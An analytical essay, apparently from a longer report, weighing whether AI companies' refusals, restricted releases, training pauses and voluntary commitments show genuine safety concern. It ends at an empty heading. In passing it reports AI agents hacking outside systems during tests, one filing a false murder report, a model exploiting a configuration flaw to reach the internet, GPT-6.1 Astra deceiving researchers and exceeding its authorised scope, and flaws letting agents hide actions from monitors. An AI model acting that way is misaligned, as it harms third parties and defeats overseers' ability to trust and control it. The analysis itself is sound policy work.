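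The other reading is that Anthropic was positioning itself in the market. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, claimed in the memorandum supporting the designation that the company had exploited the talks for public relations. He was not a neutral observer, but others reached similar conclusions. The Indian Express argued that a recent $30 billion funding round had freed Anthropic from the government's leverage, and that the refusal established it worldwide as a neutral supplier to businesses. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, doubts that the story has a hero, since the Pentagon already used Claude widely and Anthropic had integrated it with the products of Palantir, a data analytics company heavily involved in surveillance.

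Anthropic may also have expected to reach a deal. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he made his threat, and on 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". A company that expects its customer to give way is bargaining, which shows less about its principles than accepting a loss would.

By late February, Anthropic had also made it harder for itself to back down. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Giving in after that would have embarrassed even a chief executive who no longer cared about either issue. So some of the evidence about the company's motives comes from its earlier decision to take a public position, when it had less reason to expect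 such a severe response.

Both motives could have influenced the decision, since a company can believe in a principle and also know that the principle attracts customers. Some observations would still favour one explanation over the other.

| What to look for | More likely if principle decided it | More likely if positioning decided it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's position in private, before the press took an interest | the same two limits as in public | more flexible than in public |
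| Its internal forecasts before 26 February | a loss | a gain |
| The terms of any later agreement with the Pentagon | both limits survive in clear wording | vague wording that lets each side claim success |
| Its answer when another customer quietly asks for the same uses | a refusal | an acceptance |

The emails in the court record cover only the private negotiations. They are some evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, because it was already defending the same two limits in private. They do not settle the question, because a company that planned to make its case publicly later would also have wanted a consistent record. The forecasts would be the most useful evidence, but outsiders are least likely to see them.

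Suppose an observer gives Anthropic a 30% chance of being careful, and thinks that 60% of careful companies in its position would have refused, compared with 20% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the estimate rises to 56%. If the observer instead thinks that half of the careless companies would have refused for the publicity, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 34%. Most of the disagreement about Anthropic's motives is about how many careless companies would have refused.

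The restrictions protected the public less than the dispute over them might suggest. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its willingness to fight for them is evidence that it wanted to prevent the uses it objected to, but not that it could have done so.

### Tobacco, censorship and Chinese customers

The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in September 2014. It expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, out of more than $120 billion. When it announced the decision that February, it also told investors that it had identified opportunities that should offset the effect on profit, so by its own forecast the net cost was close to zero. CVS was trying to win business from insurers, employers and hospitals, and selling cigarettes made it an awkward partner for them.

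The decision still seems to have done some good. In a 2017 study of household purchases, Polinski and colleagues, some of whom worked for CVS, found that people who had bought their cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them altogether after the chain stopped selling them. This is evidence of the effect on smokers, not of why CVS did it. A company can do something useful because it is profitable, and a customer who cares only about the result doesn't need to know the motive.

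Google's sacrifice in China was harder to price. In January 2010, after hackers attacked its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. In March it began redirecting users in mainland China to its uncensored Hong Kong site. The immediate loss was modest, because Google was a distant second to its local rival Baidu and earned only a small part of its revenue in China. But it also gave up its place in a market that was certain to grow, and the goodwill it earned elsewhere was unlikely to be worth as much. Judged by expected net cost, Google's decision was probably a stronger signal than CVS's.

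In August 2018, however, journalists revealed that Google had been developing a censored search app for China under the name Dragonfly. Employees protested, and in July 2019 an executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. Since 2010, Google had changed its chief executive and the Chinese market had grown far larger. These are the type shift and power shift problems that Patell and Guest describe. An observer who understood Google's motives correctly in 2010 could still have wrongly predicted what it would do in 2018.

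In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operated. It estimated the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a larger share of its revenue than the Pentagon contract would be a few months later. The decision also had easily foreseeable benefits, since it made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude's output and pleased officials in Washington who wanted tighter controls on China's access to AI. A company that cared little about safety might have given up the revenue for those benefits. The refusal in February 2026 angered many of the same officials, so a wish to please the American government can't explain both decisions. A general concern about how states use AI could explain both, and so could a desire for a distinctive brand.

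### One issue at a time

Giving up revenue over an issue is evidence of how much a company will sacrifice on that issue, and much weaker evidence about anything else. CVS stopped selling cigarettes, but in 2022 it agreed to pay about $5 billion to settle claims over its handling of opioid prescriptions, without admitting wrongdoing. Treating the tobacco decision as proof that CVS generally put health before sales would have been overconfident.

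Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon show how narrow a company's willingness to give up revenue can be. Anthropic conceded most of its restrictions and accepted a severe penalty to keep two, both of which concerned what a customer might do with a finished model. Delaying a new model because it might be dangerous would involve a different risk and a much larger share of the company's income. In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

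## What does a company show when it withholds or restricts a product?

Outsiders can estimate how much money a company gives up when it turns down a contract, but they don't know what an AI developer would have earned from a model it holds back. The delay may have cost the developer very little, because it can still earn some of the revenue later and its older models stay on sale in the meantime. If a new model would bring in 10 a week and the old one still brings in 8, each week of delay costs 2.

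Restricted access means offering a product, or its most dangerous functions, only to chosen users. A developer may restrict access because it thinks a wider release would be dangerous, but there are at least four other possible reasons. It may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants the model. It may want the good publicity that comes from calling a model too dangerous to sell. It may be limiting supply to support a high price. Or a government may have asked for the restriction.

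The five explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen next.

| Explanation | How long it lasts | Price | Who gets access | When a competitor catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | until safeguards work or defenders have had time to prepare | low or zero for defenders | those who can reduce the harm | may end, because holding back now protects fewer people |
| Scarce computing capacity | until capacity grows or the model gets cheaper to run | high, or tight limits on use | customers who pay most for each unit of capacity | continues, even though customers leave |
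| Publicity | until attention fades | ordinary once on sale | famous names | ends quickly |
| High price | as long as buyers have no alternative | high | whoever pays | price falls and access widens |
| Government request | until officials agree to end it | unaffected | users whom officials approve | continues unless officials change their minds |

A release that follows a competitor's is weak evidence of motive, because a careful company may decide that holding back no longer protects anyone, and a careless one will want the sales. A company gives stronger evidence if it withholds a model after a competitor has released an equally capable one without limits, since by then it is losing customers and getting little publicity.

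A shortage of computing capacity explains holding back a whole model much better than it explains blocking only the model's hacking functions and selling the rest. Most customers never wanted those functions, so blocking them saves little capacity.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in convincing prose. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news in bulk. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

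OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so a high price can't explain why it delayed releasing the full model. Neither can limited computing capacity, since people who downloaded the model would have run it on their own machines. Publicity might, because newspapers in many countries covered the story and OpenAI was about to look for investors. It set up a for-profit arm in March and secured $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But a company that wanted only publicity had little reason to hold the full model back once the headlines had faded, or after two researchers at Brown University published their own version in August. OpenAI waited more than two months after that. Still, it lost so little by waiting that a careless company could have done the same.

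Anthropic risked more by holding back its first Claude model. It trained Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, explaining that an early release might have sped up competition between developers. CSET's brief contrasted this restraint with the conduct of OpenAI, which published its safety report on GPT-4 only after it had set off a race by releasing ChatGPT.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the comparison. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Altman had told her the brief could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the brief as an academic analysis. Altman's reported complaint was that a director had criticised the company in public, which doesn't settle whether the criticism was fair.

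A better argument against the comparison is that OpenAI had also held a model back. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it. Both companies had an unreleased model for much of the same period, and both released their models on 14 March 2023. The main difference was that OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT, with an older model, in November 2022.

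Anthropic probably didn't think it was giving up much when it delayed its chatbot, because few people in 2022 expected one to become so popular. The delay looks like a large sacrifice now because ChatGPT became a household name. The date of the eventual release is consistent with at least two motives for waiting. A company afraid of starting a race had less reason to wait once the race had begun, but a small company unsure whether anybody wanted a chatbot would also have released one soon after ChatGPT showed that people did.

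### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

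The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie set out the case for doubt in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had published impressive successes but no false-alarm rate, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the model reported flaws in sound code. Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure false alarms. Schneier and Lie added that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. How much this undermines Anthropic's claim depends on whether those models had to search whole programs for the flaws or started with the relevant code.

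The false-alarm rate also matters for judging Anthropic's motives. If most of the model's findings were wrong, an attacker would need expert help to use them, and the safety reason for holding the model back would be weaker. Anthropic was far better placed than outsiders to know the rate. Despite their doubts, Schneier and Lie called the decision "evidence of seriousness".

The software developer Willison (2026) defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He conceded that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a great way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He quoted the maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used pieces of software, who had noticed that security reports written with AI had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good.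 He also found the fix for one of the flaws Anthropic had described, in the operating system OpenBSD, and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

The maintainers were talking about AI tools in general, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos specifically. It reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. This independent test makes the safety explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the others, because a dangerous model can also be expensive to run and easy to publicise.

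Anthropic may have lacked the capacity to offer a large new model to everyone that spring, because its business was growing so fast. The $100 million in credits seems to be only weak evidence against this. A company short of capacity would rather sell it than give it away, but the credits were worth about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was approaching, and providing them presumably cost it less than their face value.

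The choice of partners also fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. Large software companies can repair products that millions of people use, but they are also famous and rich. Schneier on Security called it sensible to start with such companies, but argued for broader access for academic researchers and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. The safety explanation would be stronger if Anthropic had sought out these people, who bring little money or publicity.

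By mid-April OpenAI had announced that it would keep its GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public for similar reasons. Once two competitors describe their models as too dangerous to release, the description alone can't show which company is more careful.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to release such models when its safeguards were ready. But nine weeks is also long enough to complete a publicity campaign or find more capacity. The best evidence for the safety explanation would be test results showing that the safeguards were inadequate in April and adequate by June.

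### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump had signed an executive order asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

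This case fits the government explanation best because officials chose the users, so it reveals very little about OpenAI. The review was voluntary, but four months earlier the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from government business for refusing a demand. A company would have had good reason to agree whether or not it was careful.

### Astra's cyber functions

In August OpenAI restricted a model without any known request from the government. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given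 only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI would release the model soon but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

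Scarce computing capacity is a poor explanation here, since OpenAI was about to sell the rest of the model widely. Government pressure is a weaker explanation than it was for GPT-5.6, because a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. OpenAI may still have preferred to act before officials asked.

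The possibility that OpenAI restricted Astra in order to charge high prices is harder to dismiss. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. If it wanted to sell Astra's hacking skills to large organisations at a premium, it might well have started with a small, exclusive group. Knowing who the testers were and what they paid would help to settle this, but OpenAI has withheld their names and the price is unknown.

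The restrictions also affected ordinary customers, which neither publicity nor a high price explains well. In tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Those interruptions would have given a careless company a commercial reason to loosen the filters.

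OpenAI's framework required it to slow down once it suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, so it was keeping an earlier promise. But OpenAI also decided for itself whether the requirement applied. It had used that freedom to avoid publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1, but it decided that the requirement did apply to Astra, even though this would cost it more.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and through its API, even though this model too is rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The public's protection depends on how well those safeguards work, which the rating doesn't show. The standard price for developers was 20% lower than for GPT-6 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's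 *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The high-price explanation predicts the opposite for the general model, though OpenAI could still charge a premium for specialised cyber access.

### Pauses in training

A company that pauses training delays its future models as well as the current one, so a pause may cost more than restricting a product. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. During the tests, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out a week later. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

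OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stricter security had caused expensive delays to research, and that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing work of running the models it covered. The monitoring is an instalment cost that OpenAI could quietly reduce later. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said it had not paused all its research, all its training or any customer products as a group. It could therefore use at least some of the capacity left idle by the pause for other work, which would have lowered the net cost.

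OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was shorter, at 11 days, but it covered internal use of OpenAI's frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, so its own researchers presumably had to work without their best tools.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and hacked into other organisations' systems during security tests. It paused external testing, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* calls the testing pause minor and the training pause plausibly much more expensive, though smaller than OpenAI's. Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, also judged Anthropic's response narrower than OpenAI's.

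### Before and after being caught

A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of care than a pause before one, because even a careless company has reasons to pause once people are watching. Regulators may intervene, customers may leave, and a second incident could cost more than two weeks of training.

Suppose 30% of careful companies and 3% of careless ones would pause with no incident to force them. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a pause would raise an observer's estimate that the company is careful from 30% to 81%. After a public break-in, perhaps 90% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would pause. The ratio is then about 1.3, and a pause would raise the same 30% estimate to only 36%.

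The incident is evidence too. If such incidents are twice as likely at careless companies, the observer's estimate after both the incident and the pause is about 22%, lower than at the start. Had the company carried on without pausing, the estimate would have fallen to about 7%. On these invented figures, pausing reduces the damage to a company's reputation but doesn't eliminate it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, and that it presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Pausing then, when nobody outside the company would have demanded it, would have been much stronger evidence.

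A company can also uncover its own failures. In July, Anthropic began reviewing its models' activity, and it later reported embarrassing findings, which UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* summarises. Its agents had exploited flaws in websites, including some run by US government agencies, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. A careless company might have avoided looking or kept quiet, but the Hugging Face break-in had already drawn attention to such problems, and the people affected might have traced the incidents to Anthropic anyway.

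Anthropic restricted Mythos three months before it disclosed any incident, so this objection doesn't apply to the restriction. Around the same time, the company began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes the company as saying that this effort took priority over research where necessary. How a company allocates its staff is an index, a fact that is hard to fake and that the company doesn't create to send a message. However, outsiders learned of the move only when Anthropic announced it in August, and the figure comes from the company itself. Reliability work also has an obvious commercial benefit.

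### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, telling reporters that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

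OpenAI found these faults before they could harm any customer, which makes the cancellation better evidence than the pauses. But the cancellation came only about a week after the September incident, when another failure would have been especially damaging. Businesses also don't want to buy software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so a company with no interest in public safety might have cancelled the product too.

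The cost to OpenAI of cancelling the release was probably modest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came nearly two months after the cancellation. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the planned October release for a better model, and GPT-6 Astra had launched only in September.

### Have the pauses ended?

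Both of OpenAI's main pauses have ended. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had held back in the summer, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use had both resumed.

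OpenAI announced this on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted. Until then, an outsider estimating the cost of the pause from its length would have overestimated it. On 22 October, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified this.

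Anthropic's pauses have mostly ended. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but that some high-risk exercises still needed a manual review or an updated monitoring tool. It is unclear whether those exercises have restarted. Dey reports that external security tests had also resumed by that date, but Gizmodo understood the post to mean that they were still on hold. In October, however, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal tests of its agents until it was confident that it could control them.

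### Comparing the cases

The table applies the predictions to each case. Price and access don't apply to a training pause, so timing is the most useful evidence in those cases.

| Case | Duration | Price and access | After a competitor caught up | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | nearly nine months | free; smaller versions first | held back for over two more months | safety, publicity |
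| First Claude | until March 2023 | not on general sale | released after ChatGPT | safety, uncertainty about demand |
| Mythos Preview | nine weeks until Fable 5 | $100 million in credits; about 50 organisations | OpenAI restricted its own model too | safety, publicity, capacity |
| GPT-5.6 | temporary | about 20 partners approved by officials | no clear test | government request |
| Astra's cyber functions | began in September | specialist price unknown; testers mostly unnamed | no clear test | safety, high price |
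| GPT-6.1 Astra | about seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | no access | no clear test | safety, poor product quality |
| OpenAI's pauses | two weeks, then 11 days; one large run longer | does not apply | does not apply | safety, pressure after incidents |
| Anthropic's paused training | several weeks, some longer | does not apply | does not apply | safety, pressure after incidents |

Safety is a possible explanation in almost every row, partly because it fits so many outcomes. A restriction can end after nine weeks because the safeguards are ready, or continue for a year because they aren't. The safety explanation would be easier to test if a company stated in advance which results would lead it to lift a restriction, then published those results when it did.

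GPT-2 is the only case in the table where a company clearly withheld a model after someone else had released a comparable one without restrictions, and OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. No AI developer in these cases has yet faced that choice with a product worth billions.

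## How often do companies keep their voluntary promises?

AI developers rarely have to decide whether to withhold a valuable product, but they often make smaller promises, and outsiders can try to count how many they keep. This is hard because someone has to decide what a loosely worded promise required, find out what the company did, and estimate what it would have done without the promise. No study of AI companies described here does all three, so none gives a reliable rate of promise-keeping.

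### The White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to measure this is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned the point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

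The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. These figures don't match the paper's table of individual scores, which gives Palantir full marks for weight security. That would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of any area, and leave 10 companies at zero.

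A score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises, because companies scored zero wherever they disclosed nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

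Some of the scores are too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking audio and images as AI-generated, but companies that produced neither got full marks automatically. The other eight companies averaged 84%. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment did not specify how much protection was enough, so the team gave credit for any constructive step.

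The first seven signatories' commitments also covered only new models more powerful than any already in the industry, while the commitments of companies that joined in September 2023 covered only new models more powerful than their own best model. A company that released no such model had promised less than it would appear from the 30 indicators.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies do that anyway to sell them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. But these members include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write safety reports and attract more questions from governments. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require a comparison with similar companies that never signed,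 or with the signatories' own behaviour before 2023.

The public reporting commitment comes closest to a real test, because a company that didn't publish what it had promised to publish broke its commitment. Companies scored 64% on it on average. All of them described their models' capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations.

### The AI Safety Index

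The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the quality of their safety practices. Its summer edition used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

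Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, and that no company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model would help people cause serious harm.

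These grades don't measure promise-keeping either. A company that promised nothing could fail without breaking a promise, while one with an ambitious framework might get a good grade for a policy it later breaks. But the index does contain some evidence about whether companies keep their promises. The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with their own policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The index also marks down four leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause.

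The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because customers add the safety controls to those models themselves.

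The reviewer's opinions affect whether a company's safety work gets a D+ or a B, but not facts such as whether it has published a whistleblowing policy. The ranking looks more reliable than the grades, since the White House scores also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. But both rankings depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a company that is good at writing reports will do well in both.

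### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a policy.

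Ten of the original 16 were on METR's list. The missing six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the others may have thought the promise no longer mattered to them. Inflection AI, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

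Publishing a document is also an easy test to pass. The signatories had promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 policies. By that stricter standard, 45% of the signatories had kept their promise. Eight of the policies specified when the company would stop developing a model.

The count also doesn't show delays. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders and took another six months to replace it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them.

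### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem. Keeping the promise would have been a real sacrifice, because computing power was scarce and OpenAI needed it for its products.

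The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power had never come close to 20%.

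The percentage made the promise look more precise than it was. OpenAI didn't specify whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could claim that the promise is not yet due. In August 2024, after several senators had asked about the pledge, Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include product testing that OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

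The original promise also gets easier to keep over time, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply has since grown tenfold, the promised amount is now 2% of the total. OpenAI may well have used that much on related research already. Outsiders would need a breakdown of its computing use by purpose to find out, and AI developers rarely publish one.

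The evidence that the team was refused its share comes from former staff and unnamed people, who may have been aggrieved. But Leike gave part of it under his own name, and OpenAI could have answered with figures. OpenAI probably did not give the Superalignment team what most people in 2023 would have thought it was promising.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused it of omitting safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. The model was the first OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

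The promise was no longer purely voluntary, because a California law called SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the alleged violation.

OpenAI had already explained its position in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which says the company had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

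The same document concedes that OpenAI's monitoring of the model inside the company would not have met the standard for such safeguards, because it checked the model's actions only afterwards. So if the framework required those safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise. Some outside experts, including the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start. People sometimes write policies that are broader than they intend, and a safeguard against a model escaping or sabotaging research makes more sense when the model can act alone for a long time. But OpenAI announced this reading on the day it released a product that would otherwise have breached the policy. The clarification would have been much more convincing six months earlier, before OpenAI knew which model it would affect.

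OpenAI also handled two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex differently. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. US government testers, whose findings appear in the same document, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to defend the assumption that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove the assumption wrong.

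After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder argued that a model that had hacked a company over several days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The break-in therefore raises doubts about OpenAI's later safeguards, but is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

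By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches of the law in 2026. According to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in Romania's Capital relaying a Fortune report, OpenAI adopted another framework in May that required it to assign every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project found no such levels in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it complies with the law. It could have assigned the levels without publishing them, so their absence from the reports is stronger evidence of a breach if the framework also promised publication.

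A court may examine some of OpenAI's promises. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and called its safety assurances deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The case may never settle whether OpenAI misread its own framework in February.

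Other developers have had similar disputes. In August 2025 xAI said it would not release any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit didn't apply to a model built for writing code. A later model lied 49% of the time. The limit may have begun to work, or xAI may have trained the model to pass that particular test.

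The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list of cases leaves out developers that run every test they promised. The list therefore can't show how often companies keep their promises.

### Chemical plants and emissions targets

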